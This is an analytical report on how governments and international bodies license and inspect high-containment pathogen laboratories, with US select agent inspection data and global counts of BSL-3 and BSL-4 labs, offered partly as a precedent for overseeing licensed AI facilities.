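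An unlicensed business can go unnoticed under these arrangements. Gillum and colleagues cite an illegal biotechnology company in Reedley, California, that stored human pathogens without proper safeguards until officials found it by chance. If similar rules for AI applied only to publicly funded research, they would miss most work on the most capable systems, because companies fund that work themselves.

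### China

China requires more approvals before a laboratory can work with a dangerous pathogen. The main rules are the State Council's *Regulations on Biosafety Management of Pathogenic Microorganism Laboratories* (2004), which cover every laboratory that handles microorganisms capable of causing disease in people or animals. The national health authority supervises laboratories concerned with human health, and the veterinary authority supervises those concerned with animals. Local governments, down to county level, have responsibilities in their own areas.

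Under the 2004 text, the science ministry must agree to the construction of a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory. Article 20 then requires the laboratory to pass national accreditation, and the resulting certificate is valid for five years. The accrediting body is the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS). Its *Accreditation Criteria for Laboratory Bio-safety* (2006) adopted a national standard, GB 19489, which has chapters on facilities and equipment as well as hazard assessment, protective clothing and management. Chinese accreditation is rather like facility certification elsewhere, because the assessors examine the containment as well as the organisation's competence.

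An accredited laboratory still needs approval for its experiments. Until 2018 it also needed a certificate of eligibility for high-risk work. The Ministry of Health's 2006 approval measures set out the procedure for obtaining one. The State Council's 2018 revision removed the certificate requirement but kept the requirement for experiments to be approved.

Under the National Health Commission's newer measures on approving high-risk experiments, the national authority decides every BSL-4 application, as well as BSL-3 applications for pathogens in China's first category, the most dangerous. (China numbers its categories in the opposite direction to WHO's risk groups.) Provincial authorities can approve other high-risk work at BSL-3.

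Under the 2018 revision, a county health or veterinary department can order a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory to stop high-risk work it is doing without approval. Officials then supervise as the pathogens are destroyed or transferred to an official collection. If the work spreads disease, the institution must remove or dismiss the people responsible, who may also face prosecution. The health and veterinary authorities must regularly exchange information on the number and location of laboratories and the high-risk work they do.

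The requirements are lighter at the lower levels. The Shandong Provincial Health Commission's 2025 guidance on laboratory checks describes a filing system for BSL-1 and BSL-2 laboratories, backed by site visits.

It is harder to judge from China's rules how well its system works. Zhao and Zhu (2023) reviewed the country's rules for high-level pathogen laboratories and identified problems with supervision, technical standards, institutional responsibility and training. Their criticism carries some weight because both work at the China National Center for Biotechnology Development. GAO also found that the Chinese documents it examined did not require security checks, like those the FBI performs in the United States, on people who handle high-risk agents.

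### Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act covers both publicly and privately funded laboratories. With some exemptions, anyone who works with a human pathogen in Risk Group 2 or above needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, so a company would need one before it started growing tuberculosis bacteria. Licence holders must follow the Canadian Biosafety Standard, so detailed requirements of the kind that the BMBL only recommends are legally binding in Canada. The agency can inspect laboratories and suspend or revoke their licences.

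In Australia, the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator certifies facilities for work with genetically modified organisms at four levels of physical containment, PC1 to PC4. It can attach conditions to a certificate and suspend or cancel it. Separate national rules cover security-sensitive agents, and state governments have their own responsibilities, so a certificate does not cover everything a maximum-containment laboratory might do.

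The United Kingdom has no single licence for high-containment laboratories. The COSHH regulations on hazardous substances require employers to assess and control the risk to their workers. The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, enforces these regulations, and its inspectors can issue a prohibition notice that stops dangerous work immediately. Laboratories that handle listed animal pathogens need a separate licence.

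An accident led Britain to separate laboratory inspection from funding. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease virus escaped through a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site at Pirbright. The agriculture department had been licensing and inspecting work there while also paying for much of it, which gave it an interest in keeping the laboratories open even if it was conscientious. After an independent review, the Health and Safety Executive took over the inspections.

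The length of a licence also varies widely between countries. Garbuglia and colleagues report that laboratories must renew their licences every year in Canada and the Philippines and every three years in Australia, while England and Germany issue permanent licences. This is a simplification, since a Canadian licence for lower-risk pathogens can last several years. A permanent licence need not mean weak control if inspectors visit often and can stop the work, and annual renewal offers little protection if nobody scrutinises it.

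### What GAO compared

GAO's study of February 2026 compared US biosafety documents with those of ten other members of the G20, a group of large economies that also includes the European and African Unions. It derived ten key components from the BMBL:

1. risk assessments
2. a biosafety programme
3. a biosecurity programme, to prevent theft and misuse
4. occupational health
5. emergency and incident response
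6. institutional policies
7. research review and oversight
8. personnel training
9. inventory management
10. material transport

Analysts then looked for equivalent passages in each member's laws, regulations, policies and guidelines. They divided the components into smaller parts and rated a part "comparable" if a document contained all or almost all of the US elements.

| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable |
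|---|---:|---:|---:|
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Japan's poor score reflects which documents GAO counted. GAO left the Japanese documents out of this comparison because they covered narrower groups of organisms than the BMBL does, such as genetically modified ones. Officials told GAO that research institutes generally take the rules on modified organisms into account in other work too. GAO also excluded biosafety manuals published by two Japanese universities because the government had not written them.

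Security was a common weakness. The documents of Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom had nothing comparable on a biosecurity programme, and neither they nor the African Union's had anything comparable on inventories. A second GAO comparison covered the extra US precautions for high-risk agents and research, which affect nine of the ten components. Canada's documents were comparable on seven of the nine, and Australia's and China's on six each. GAO acknowledged that some governments may keep such documents secret.

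In its comparison, GAO did not examine whether anyone enforces the documents, and it did not separate requirements from recommendations. Because the benchmark was the advisory BMBL, Canada received no extra credit for making similar measures compulsory. A country that controlled the same risks differently could also score badly. The table is useful for finding topics that a government may have neglected, but it is a poor guide to which country's laboratories are safest.

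GAO asked members to comment on its findings, and seven responded. It did not send its findings to South Africa, because US State Department officials said this would conflict with US policy towards the country at the time.

### ISO 35001

ISO 35001, published in 2019, was the first international standard for managing biological risk in laboratories. It describes a management system, meaning the routines an organisation uses to find its risks, assign responsibility for them and correct its mistakes. An outside auditor can examine those routines and issue a certificate.

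Garbuglia and colleagues explain that if the imaginary university decided to add Marburg virus to its Ebola research, the standard's clause on managing change would require it to review all its procedures and safety measures, tell staff about the new agent and retrain them where necessary. Other clauses require scheduled maintenance, including filter replacement, and a register of incidents. The university would also have to supervise the firms that service its autoclaves and collect its waste. It should watch for "weak signals" such as repeated small equipment faults, which may come before a serious failure.

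The auditor could therefore confirm that the university replaces its filters on schedule. But the standard does not set a maximum leakage rate for the walls or specify how many exhaust fans the building needs. Garbuglia and colleagues argue more broadly that no certification system has the authority to verify a laboratory building's structural integrity. That is fair for the international systems, but too sweeping if it includes national ones such as China's, which assess facilities.

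The standard also cannot determine which biosafety level a procedure needs. Garbuglia and colleagues give the example of diagnostic work on Crimean–Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, for which France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom are among the countries that recommend BSL-4. The United States and South Africa allow it at BSL-3, and Bulgaria, Turkey and Serbia recommend BSL-2. Laboratories doing this work at all three levels could in principle hold the same ISO certificate.

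Few laboratories seem to be certified to ISO 35001. Several European countries make little use of the standard, according to Garbuglia and colleagues, and some have no accredited body able to carry out the audits. RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), a commentary by the epidemiologist Adejare Atanda, claims that none of the dozens of BSL-4 laboratories mapped by the researchers Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz had "signed" ISO 35001. Laboratories do not sign ISO standards, so this presumably means that none had formally adopted it. The standard is voluntary and costs money to follow, and national authorities generally do not require a certificate before they authorise a laboratory, so laboratories have little reason to pay for one.

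### Smallpox, polio and rinderpest

No international body has a general mandate to inspect BSL-4 laboratories or even to collect reports on them, as RAND points out. There are exceptions for three viruses that are eradicated or close to it. Once a disease has gone from the wild, a laboratory is one of the few places it could return from, and governments have been more willing to accept outside scrutiny in these cases.

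After WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed or transferred their stocks of the virus until only two repositories remained, one in the US and one in Russia. Resolutions of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, allow both to keep the virus for approved research and authorize WHO to inspect them. An advisory committee reviews the proposed experiments. WHO teams of biosafety specialists are supposed to visit each site every two years, and WHO publishes their reports.

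This is the most fully developed of the three schemes, since both repositories have been through several rounds of inspection. But WHO inspectors enter with the host government's consent, and they can't close a laboratory or seize its virus. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave WHO, so future inspections in Atlanta are less certain.

The inspectors also see only what a government has declared. Even a perfect inspection of the repository in Atlanta would not have revealed the old boxes of vials that staff found in 2014 in an unsecured storage area on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Garbuglia and colleagues note that the vials dated from 1946 to 1964 and that some contained smallpox virus.

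Far more places have a reason to keep poliovirus, because manufacturers grow large quantities of it for vaccines. In 2014 a vaccine plant in Belgium accidentally released wild poliovirus type 3 into wastewater, according to Garbuglia and colleagues. WHO's plan asks countries to destroy samples they do not need and keep the rest in a small number of designated "poliovirus-essential facilities".

Each country that hosts these facilities sets up a national authority for containment, whose auditors check each facility against WHO's requirements, so WHO does not inspect them all itself. An international commission of experts reviews the authority's findings before endorsing a certificate. A facility first receives a certificate of participation, which shows that the country and the commission accept it as a candidate. It may then receive an interim certificate while it corrects remaining faults,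 and finally a full certificate of containment.

In a 2018 resolution, the World Health Assembly urged countries to bring their facilities into the scheme by the end of 2019. That year, about 26 countries planned to keep the virus in more than 70 facilities, but several years later most of the facilities in the scheme were still at an early stage. Some governments had to create an authority and train auditors before audits could begin. A facility may also need expensive building work, and a vaccine plant cannot simply close in the meantime.

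The UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health jointly approve facilities to hold rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle on a huge scale until its eradication in 2011. Under resolutions of their member countries, the two organisations ask laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to an approved facility. International experts visit each applicant before it is approved.

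The first approvals came in 2015 and covered institutes in Ethiopia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since then, many other laboratories have destroyed or transferred their samples, although some countries have been slow to do so. In 2019 the Pirbright Institute destroyed its own large collection after sequencing the viruses' genomes, because a digital record met most research needs and could not leak from a freezer. (Someone could in theory rebuild the virus from its sequence, so the risk did not fall to zero.)

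The three schemes are a reasonable precedent for supervising a few licensed AI facilities, but a weaker one for inspecting every high-containment laboratory. Their organisers were trying to reduce the number of holders, whereas most governments with BSL-4 laboratories want to keep or expand them. The polio scheme is probably the most informative because it covered dozens of sites and commercial operators, where delays became serious.

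### A single US agency

Gillum and colleagues propose putting the scattered US rules under a new National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. It would run the select agent programme, issue import permits for biological materials, and oversee dual-use research and laboratory animals. It would also write binding standards for how high-containment facilities are designed, built and certified. Most importantly, it would keep a register of every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory and use it to plan inspections, so the government would know about the tuberculosis company's laboratory.

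The proposed agency is designed around five elements of effective oversight that GAO set out earlier: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency and enforcement authority. Independence is a particular problem at present because CDC helps run the select agent programme and also operates laboratories that handle select agents, while NIH both funds research and writes rules for it. The new agency would not conduct or fund high-risk research, although it could pay for safety studies that use less hazardous substitutes. Heye and colleagues also recommend an independent body that covers all research on high-risk pathogens, whoever funds it.

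Gillum and colleagues acknowledge obstacles. Congress would have to pass new laws to cover privately funded work. Moving programmes out of several departments would cause legal and administrative trouble, and the agency would need new money because much of its work is not currently assigned to anyone. They also expect resistance from interest groups that would rather stay unregulated. But they warn that if Congress waits for a serious accident, it may pass a hastier and less careful law.

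The proposal's breadth is harder to defend. An agency responsible for airtight laboratories, gene drives, DNA orders and the welfare of laboratory mice could easily neglect the few sites where a failure would be worst. Congress could close the largest gap with a narrower law that required every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory to register and accept inspection. This law would leave CDC's conflict of interest in place, but the government would not have to reorganise half a dozen agencies first.

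### An international auditor

Garbuglia and colleagues propose an independent international body "similar in concept" to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new body's engineers, virologists and security specialists would assess how well laboratory buildings can withstand damage, what work goes on inside and whether the institution has enough money for maintenance. Checking maintenance funding is a good idea because a foreign donor may pay for an expensive laboratory that the host country can't afford to run.

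The proposal is only a few sentences long and leaves out most of the difficult details, such as who would pay, which laboratories would have to take part and what would happen after a bad report. The paper also acknowledges that it does not analyse national licensing laws in detail or draw on consultation with national authorities.

The comparison with the IAEA also has problems. IAEA inspectors work under legal agreements that states have accepted, and they can measure nuclear material and compare the amount with a state's records. An inspector would learn much less from counting vials of a virus, because the virus can multiply from a single vial. Biology also has no similar agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding verification system, according to Stanford FSI's *Glaring Gaps in Governance for High-Risk Life Science Laboratories*. Governments also worry that foreign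 inspectors would learn military or commercial secrets.

The Stanford article suggests that countries with well-established BSL-4 laboratories should designate national agencies to inspect their high-risk laboratories every year and report to an international body. International inspectors could then concentrate on countries with less experience. This would be cheaper and easier for governments to accept, but it relies on national inspectors to report embarrassing faults at prestigious national laboratories. An international review of national audits, as in the polio scheme, would be a useful safeguard.

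RAND proposes a different role for WHO. Countries would have to report laboratory accidents, much as the International Health Regulations already require them to report dangerous outbreaks. They could also volunteer for an outside assessment of their laboratories every two years. Both measures would need the World Health Assembly's approval. The pandemic agreement the Assembly adopted in May 2025 contains only two references to managing biological risk in laboratories.

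## What inspection records show about whether the system works

The United States already collects the kind of accident reports that RAND wants from every country, but only for select agents. It publishes yearly totals. The latest full set covers 2024, and the 2025 report does not seem to have been published yet.

At the end of 2024, 230 entities were registered with the Federal Select Agent Program. An entity is usually a whole institution, such as a university, and may run several laboratories. Of the 230, 181 were approved to work at BSL-3 and eight at BSL-4, five of which belonged to the federal government. Inspectors carried out 196 inspections during the year, or about 0.85 per entity. The programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. According to the programme, no release caused illness or death, or spread to other workers or the community. The programme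 did not suspend or revoke any registrations.

The programme concluded that most of its entities comply with the rules. It is harder to establish whether its inspections caused the good results.

### What counts as a release

The rate of about 1.2 releases per entity (273 releases across 230 entities) sounds alarming but is misleading, partly because of what counts as a "release" and partly because of who files the reports.

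A release is an event that exposes a worker to a select agent or lets the agent past the primary barriers, even if nobody becomes infected. Exposure is defined broadly and includes, for example, any "reasonably anticipated" contact with the skin or eyes, according to a programme document obtained under freedom of information law by Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative legal group. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, a 90-day internal study that the agency's director ordered in 2015, criticised the term "release" because it could describe either a vial spilled inside a safety cabinet or anthrax spores escaping into the surrounding community.

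Many of the reports also come from laboratories that the programme does not register. For example, a hospital technician investigating a patient's unexplained fever might grow a blood sample on an open bench and find *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that includes several select agents. The hospital would then have an exposure to report, even though it had no reason to expect a select agent. According to programme figures in Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*, non-registered laboratories filed 127 of the 193 release reports in 2018. In 2020, they filed 84 of the 92 reports about people handling an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment.

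If registered entities filed the same share of reports in 2024 as in 2018, they accounted for about 93 of the 273:

273 × 66/193 ≈ 93, and 93 ÷ 230 ≈ 0.4

A typical registered entity would then report a release about once every two and a half years. This estimate is rough because the share may have changed.

A loss means that a laboratory cannot account for some material. The nine losses in 2024 come to about one for every 26 entities. One entity later found its missing material, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping errors.

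The number of release reports has grown. Steenhuysen (2016) reported in Reuters that there were 199 potential exposures in 2015. Laboratories may have become more careless or more willing to report, and the totals don't show which. A regulator might reasonably worry more about a large laboratory that never reports a spill than about one that reports three a year.

### How an inspection proceeds

The programme inspects a laboratory before registering it and before each renewal, with at least one "verification" inspection in between. It aims to visit BSL-4 laboratories every year. In February 2017, officials decided to make all verification inspections unannounced, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit of the programme.

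One or two people can inspect a simple laboratory in a day, while a large site may take ten people a couple of weeks. Inspectors read the safety and security plans, training records and inventories, walk through the rooms and interview staff, using checklists based on the BMBL and the regulations. The programme's online system shows laboratories in advance what inspectors will assess, which helps conscientious laboratories prepare but also shows careless ones which problems to fix before the visit.

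After the visit, inspectors decide which of their observations are departures from the regulations and how serious each is. They may consult the programme's leaders and lawyers before sending the laboratory a final report. The laboratory then uploads proof that it has corrected the faults. In October 2024, Virginia Tech (2024) recorded an unannounced inspection of one of its BSL-3 laboratories. The same monthly summary lists an inspection response with two departures, one moderate and one minor, and a general concern.

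The Federal Select Agent Program aims to issue each final report within 30 business days, counted from the Monday after the inspection. When a report is late, the laboratory may also be late in fixing the faults it describes. In 2025, the program met this target for 144 of 164 reports, or 88 per cent. Nineteen of the 20 late reports followed a 43-day gap in government funding, and the other was one day late. This is much better than in 2016, when GAO found that 27 per cent of CDC's reports missed the target and the slowest took 224 business days.

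The 164 reports include seven for visits in 2024 and omit 12 visits in December 2025 that had not yet produced a report. Adjusting for both gives about 169 inspections in 2025, 14 per cent fewer than in 2024. The funding gap probably explains much of the fall, because it limited staffing for six weeks.

### From a corrected fault to a lost registration

The programme explains how it grades departures in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*.

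| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely to be an immediate threat, but below safe and secure practice | No yearly drill; copying errors in the inventory |
| Moderate | Could become a threat if the laboratory does not correct it | No safety cups or sealed rotors for a centrifuge; no yearly internal inspection |
| Serious | An immediate threat, or a sign that the whole system needs improvement | Select agents in an unregistered room; failure to follow a validated inactivation method; refusing inspectors access |

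For an ordinary departure, the laboratory corrects the fault and sends evidence that it has done so. If a laboratory has a history of repeated departures, the programme monitors it more closely and may visit again. A laboratory with several serious or repeated departures must either resolve them all within 30 days or agree to a corrective action plan with deadlines and progress reports. The plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that cannot meet the 30-day limit has a clear reason to accept one.

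The programme can order immediate action on urgent dangers, such as a BSL-3 laboratory without inward airflow, a failed exhaust filter where the agent requires one, or a broken system for treating liquid waste. An order can close one room or stop one researcher's work while the rest of the institution continues to operate. The programme sent two observations requiring immediate action in 2025.

A full suspension covers the whole institution, and the programme refers every full suspension to outside investigators. The programme revokes a registration when the institution is unwilling or unable to follow the rules and has become a threat, or when it cannot keep the agents secure even in storage. The programme can also refer cases for civil penalties at any stage, or tell the FBI about a possible crime.

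In 2024, one entity entered a corrective action plan, one case went to the agriculture department's investigators, and 14 matters went to the FBI. Enforcement was heavier in 2015. Six facilities accepted corrective plans that year, and the programme referred 20 for investigation and suspended three, according to Healio's *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015* (2016).

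Laboratories may have improved in the meantime. The programme may also have become more lenient, or 2015 may have been unusual because of the accidents that had just embarrassed several government laboratories. CDC's reviewers observed that year that the programme had few penalties and that these were hard to match to the violation. It settled most cases by negotiating a corrective plan. A year without suspensions could therefore mean that no laboratory deserved one, or that officials were reluctant to use such a drastic penalty.

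### What inspectors found in 2014 and 2015

*Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections* (Bjork and Sosin, 2017) is the fullest public analysis of inspection findings. It covers 296 inspections that CDC led in 2014 and 2015, which produced 1,153 observations about biosafety and 1,114 about security, or almost eight observations per inspection. Bjork and Sosin gave each observation a risk score based on how serious it seemed, then compared the total scores for different kinds of laboratory and inspection.

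Equipment and facility problems were the largest category of biosafety observations, at 28 per cent, and access restrictions were the largest category of security observations, at 33 per cent. Containment problems and inventory errors were the most common of the more serious observations.

The median biosafety score was 13 for BSL-4 inspections and 5 for the others. Scores are cumulative, and a BSL-4 site has far more equipment to examine, so a long inspection with several specialists will probably find more problems. The higher score does not necessarily mean that BSL-4 laboratories were worse run. The median security score was zero for BSL-4 inspections and 4 for the others. Commercial entities scored highest overall, at 17, and state and local government entities lowest, at 8. Federal and academic entities both scored 10.

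In unannounced inspections, 21 per cent of biosafety observations were in the upper risk levels, compared with 12 per cent in announced ones. For security observations, the shares were 18 and 7 per cent. Laboratories may have hidden or hurriedly corrected serious faults before announced visits. The programme may also have made more surprise visits to laboratories it already distrusted, which would produce the same pattern. Bjork and Sosin suggested that more unannounced inspections could help, which seems right under either explanation.

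Their study is not independent of the programme. In 2016 Healio quoted Sosin referring to "our continued efforts to improve the program", and the risk scores depend on judgement. But people trying to protect the programme's reputation would be unlikely to publish 2,267 faults.

*CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program*, a 2017 study by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found at least one departure from requirements at every entity between 2013 and 2015. So "compliant" in the programme's conclusion about 2024 is probably closer in meaning to "without serious or persistent violations" than to "without faults".

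### Differences between inspectors

Some laboratories told CDC's reviewers in 2015 that inspectors varied in skill and approach. The reviewers recommended more inspection items that inspectors could count or measure, and extra training and coordination for items that required judgement. GAO heard similar complaints two years later. Several laboratories said inspectors had presented their own ideas of good practice as legal requirements.

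Staff shortages made this worse. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs the agriculture department's half of the programme. At one point, it had a security specialist inspecting ventilation systems, which were outside his expertise. It hired a facilities specialist in August 2017. GAO also heard that inspectors spent time checking that nicknames in laboratory records matched registered names, such as "Rob" for "Robert", a rule that is easy to apply consistently but does very little to contain a virus.

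Inspectors also depend on laboratories to inspect themselves each year. In 2018, HHS OIG found that nearly all CDC inspectors thought unclear requirements or insufficient training hindered these internal inspections or their own oversight of them.

By September 2020, the programme had created 12 training courses for new inspectors and six for experienced staff. It had also begun to schedule inspections by risk, based on each laboratory's size, agents and past violations. These steps are sensible, but Bjork and Sosin's figures and the complaints to CDC are too old to show whether the changes worked.

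### Inspecting their own departments' laboratories

APHIS and CDC both own laboratories that the programme regulates. Most of these laboratories were in other divisions, outside the inspectors' chain of command, but GAO concluded in 2017 that the programme lacked structural independence from some of the laboratories it oversaw.

The two agencies had tried to deal with the conflict by inspecting each other's laboratories. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS was to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories. A 2015 amendment put CDC in charge of inspecting the agriculture department's laboratories, but APHIS led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories later that year. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment. Even when APHIS led an inspection at a CDC laboratory, CDC inspectors took part because they knew more about human diseases.

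Officials told GAO that this arrangement helped because inspectors who did not recognise a technique or piece of equipment could ask scientists elsewhere in the agency, which is valuable in a field with few experts. A completely separate inspectorate would have to hire such experts or borrow them from the laboratories it inspects.

There is some evidence of unequal treatment. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2016 report that shares its main title with the later audit, examined incidents in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely. The programme referred such incidents at various laboratories for investigation, but did not refer two that occurred in 2014 within the health department, which includes CDC. GAO blamed the lack of written criteria. Two cases cannot prove favouritism, but avoiding such suspicion is a major reason to have an independent inspector.

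The programme adopted a joint procedure in December 2017 to make sure each agency leads inspections of the other's laboratories. It also commissioned an outside review, completed in March 2019, which made eight recommendations on independence. GAO now lists all 11 of its own recommendations as implemented, but the programme is still inside the same two agencies.

### Faults that inspectors missed

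An inspector at Pirbright in 2007 could have found every cabinet, filter and airlock in order but missed the damaged wastewater pipe. Pipes that carry live virus are part of the containment, even if they are buried outside the laboratory.

According to Garbuglia and colleagues, the foot-and-mouth strain that escaped dated from 1967 and was no longer circulating, but manufacturers still used it for vaccines. This pointed clearly to a laboratory. If the pipe had leaked a common strain, people might have thought the outbreak was natural, and the leak could have continued.

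The failures at the CDC in 2014 were procedural. Staff did not properly inactivate anthrax bacteria. In a separate accident, a BSL-3 influenza laboratory contaminated a mild H9N2 virus with the far more dangerous H5N1 strain and sent the mixture to an agriculture department laboratory, where staff discovered the contamination.

Inspectors had not been checking for this kind of failure. Some of the experts GAO consulted said the programme had paid too little attention to whether procedures were safe and effective, and some thought this had contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. The programme replied that laboratories were responsible for validating their procedures. APHIS officials added that it is much easier to check for a lock on a door than to measure whether people work safely. Congress had also created the programme in response to terrorism, so inspectors concentrated on theft,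 although laboratories had reported no thefts since reporting began in 2003.

A military laboratory had a similar problem for much longer. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 others over 12 years. Renewal inspections take place every three years, so inspectors should have visited about four times in that period. In January 2017, revised rules added specific requirements for validating inactivation, which inspectors can now check.

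Garbuglia and colleagues also cite a study of 309 laboratory incidents from 2000 to 2021, including both infections of workers and escapes from laboratories. The incidents involved 51 pathogens, and eight were fatal. The study attributed 69.3 per cent of the incidents to procedural errors by staff. About three-quarters of the escapes involved Risk Group 3 agents, and fewer than 7 per cent involved Risk Group 4.

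The 69.3 per cent figure probably makes human and equipment causes look more separate than they are. Investigators may name the last person who made a mistake and stop there. When a student in Singapore caught SARS in 2003 from a contaminated virus sample, for example, the laboratory also had poor training and records, filter problems and malfunctioning equipment. The study includes only recorded incidents.

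Small mistakes are common. Garbuglia and colleagues mention fluorescent-tracer experiments that found between one and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending partly on experience. A researcher who pipettes 200 times a day would make an error about once a week at the lowest rate and about five times a day at the highest. Most of these errors would be harmless, and an inspector who visits once a year would see almost none of them.

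### How much a clean record can prove

According to the programme, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has not killed a laboratory worker since 2003 or caused any reported illness among the public. The claim does not rule out workers who fell ill and recovered. This record is reassuring, but 22 years is a short time to measure how often a very rare event happens.

Suppose that such events happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per year across all registered laboratories. The probability of seeing none in 22 years is *e*^(−22*r*). Setting this at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the record cannot comfortably rule out:

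*e*^(−22*r*) = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 0.14

That is about one event every seven years. The true rate could be much lower, but the clean record alone cannot show that it is. A few licensed AI facilities would have an even shorter record. After five years without an escape, the same calculation could not rule out an average of one escape every 20 months.

The calculation also depends on somebody noticing and reporting every event. Laboratories file the reports themselves, and a report may lead to an investigation. Garbuglia and colleagues think more laboratory accidents happen worldwide than are recorded, because many are not subject to compulsory reporting or to penalties for not reporting. US law requires reports about select agents, but an infection with a long incubation period can be difficult to trace to a laboratory even when everyone is honest. Outsiders can't easily check, since the programme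 does not publish the locations of laboratories, the agents they hold or the details of violations.

Even complete reporting would not show how much the inspections had contributed to safety. People who handle Ebola virus have strong reasons to be careful whether or not an inspector is coming, and their employers, funders and insurers also demand precautions. Inspected laboratories could be compared with similar ones that nobody inspects, such as a private company growing tuberculosis bacteria, but no one collects accident figures for the uninspected ones. In 2008, GAO found good perimeter security at three BSL-4 laboratories and weaknesses at two others that CDC had approved anyway. The three better-protected sites had to meet extra requirements from the agencies that owned or controlled them, so their better security could not be attributed to the select agent rules.

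The programme could learn more by choosing laboratories at random for an extra unannounced visit, then comparing the faults inspectors find there a year later with those found at the other laboratories. It would need to keep the selection secret, and because there are only eight BSL-4 entities, most of the results would have to come from BSL-3 laboratories.

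## How many maximum-containment laboratories there are, and how well they are overseen

The US programme's figure of eight BSL-4 entities is exact because US law requires anyone who holds Ebola virus to register. However, Garbuglia and colleagues note that there is no comprehensive international registry of BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories, and the recent worldwide totals they cite for BSL-4 range from 43 to 110.

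### Counting the laboratories

King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* gives the most detailed public count of maximum-containment laboratories. The count comes from Global BioLabs, a mapping project that Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz started in 2021. Its researchers began with earlier lists, searched institutions' websites and scientific papers, contacted the laboratories and asked an international group of experts to review the results. Countries define the top level differently, so the project counted a laboratory as BSL-4 if it met WHO's criteria for maximum containment.

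Garbuglia and colleagues also cite a WHO count and a much higher one by Muluneh and colleagues (2025), who mapped BSL-3 laboratories as well. GAO lists countries but gives no total number of laboratories.

| Count | BSL-4 laboratories | Countries | Planned sites |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Global BioLabs, 2021 | 59 | 23 | Included |
| Global BioLabs, 2023 | 69 | 27 | Included (15 planned, 3 under construction) |
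| WHO | 43 | Not given | Not stated |
| Muluneh and colleagues, 2025 | 110 | 34 | Not stated |
| GAO, 2026 | No total | 19 and Taiwan operating | 4 more countries planning or building |

Only 51 of the 69 laboratories in the 2023 count were working. News reports sometimes mix up the two figures. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023), for example, placed 51 laboratories in 27 countries, although some of those countries had only planned laboratories.

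WHO's figure is lower than Global BioLabs' count of working laboratories, so it may be older or use a stricter definition. The figure of 110 is harder to explain, because Global BioLabs counted only 69 even with every known planned site included. About 46 per cent of the 110, or 51 laboratories, are in WHO's European Region, while Global BioLabs found 26 in Europe. WHO's region extends into Central Asia, but that adds only Kazakhstan from the 27 countries on the Global BioLabs list.

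One possible reason for the difference is that the counts use different units. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe*, a review from the early 2010s, describes eight facilities in the European Union that contained at least 20 separate subunits. Counting subunits instead of facilities would give a total at least two and a half times as high. This would be enough to explain the difference in Europe, though Garbuglia and colleagues do not say which unit Muluneh's team used.

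Older US figures show how much unfinished sites can affect laboratory counts. For 2008, the Federation of American Scientists listed 12 BSL-4 laboratories in the country and GAO listed five. Garbuglia and colleagues find such discrepancies worrying, but three of the Federation's 12 were still under construction and two had an unconfirmed status. Without those, the counts are seven and five.

GAO's list from February 2026 does not independently confirm the Global BioLabs count, because a footnote shows that GAO took it from the project's online map. The list has 24 countries (counting Taiwan), three fewer than the 2023 report. Some governments may have dropped plans announced during the pandemic, or the map's compilers may have reclassified some sites. GAO does not say which countries are no longer listed.

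### BSL-3 laboratories are harder to count

Muluneh and colleagues found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47.1 per cent of them (about 1,650) in the United States. The US figure is plausible given the 1,362 that *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports for 2008. Only 181 entities had approval for select agent work at BSL-3 in 2024. Some may run several laboratories, but many US BSL-3 laboratories probably still hold no select agents and so fall outside the Federal Select Agent Program.

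For *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched English-language scientific papers from 2006 to 2021 for institutions that reported BSL-3 work. This method misses laboratories that publish nothing, such as a hospital laboratory that only diagnoses tuberculosis. It also favours countries whose scientists describe their methods in English. *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, a 2025 article on Brazil, partly acknowledges this bias by linking the United States' high count to grant rules that require researchers to publish.

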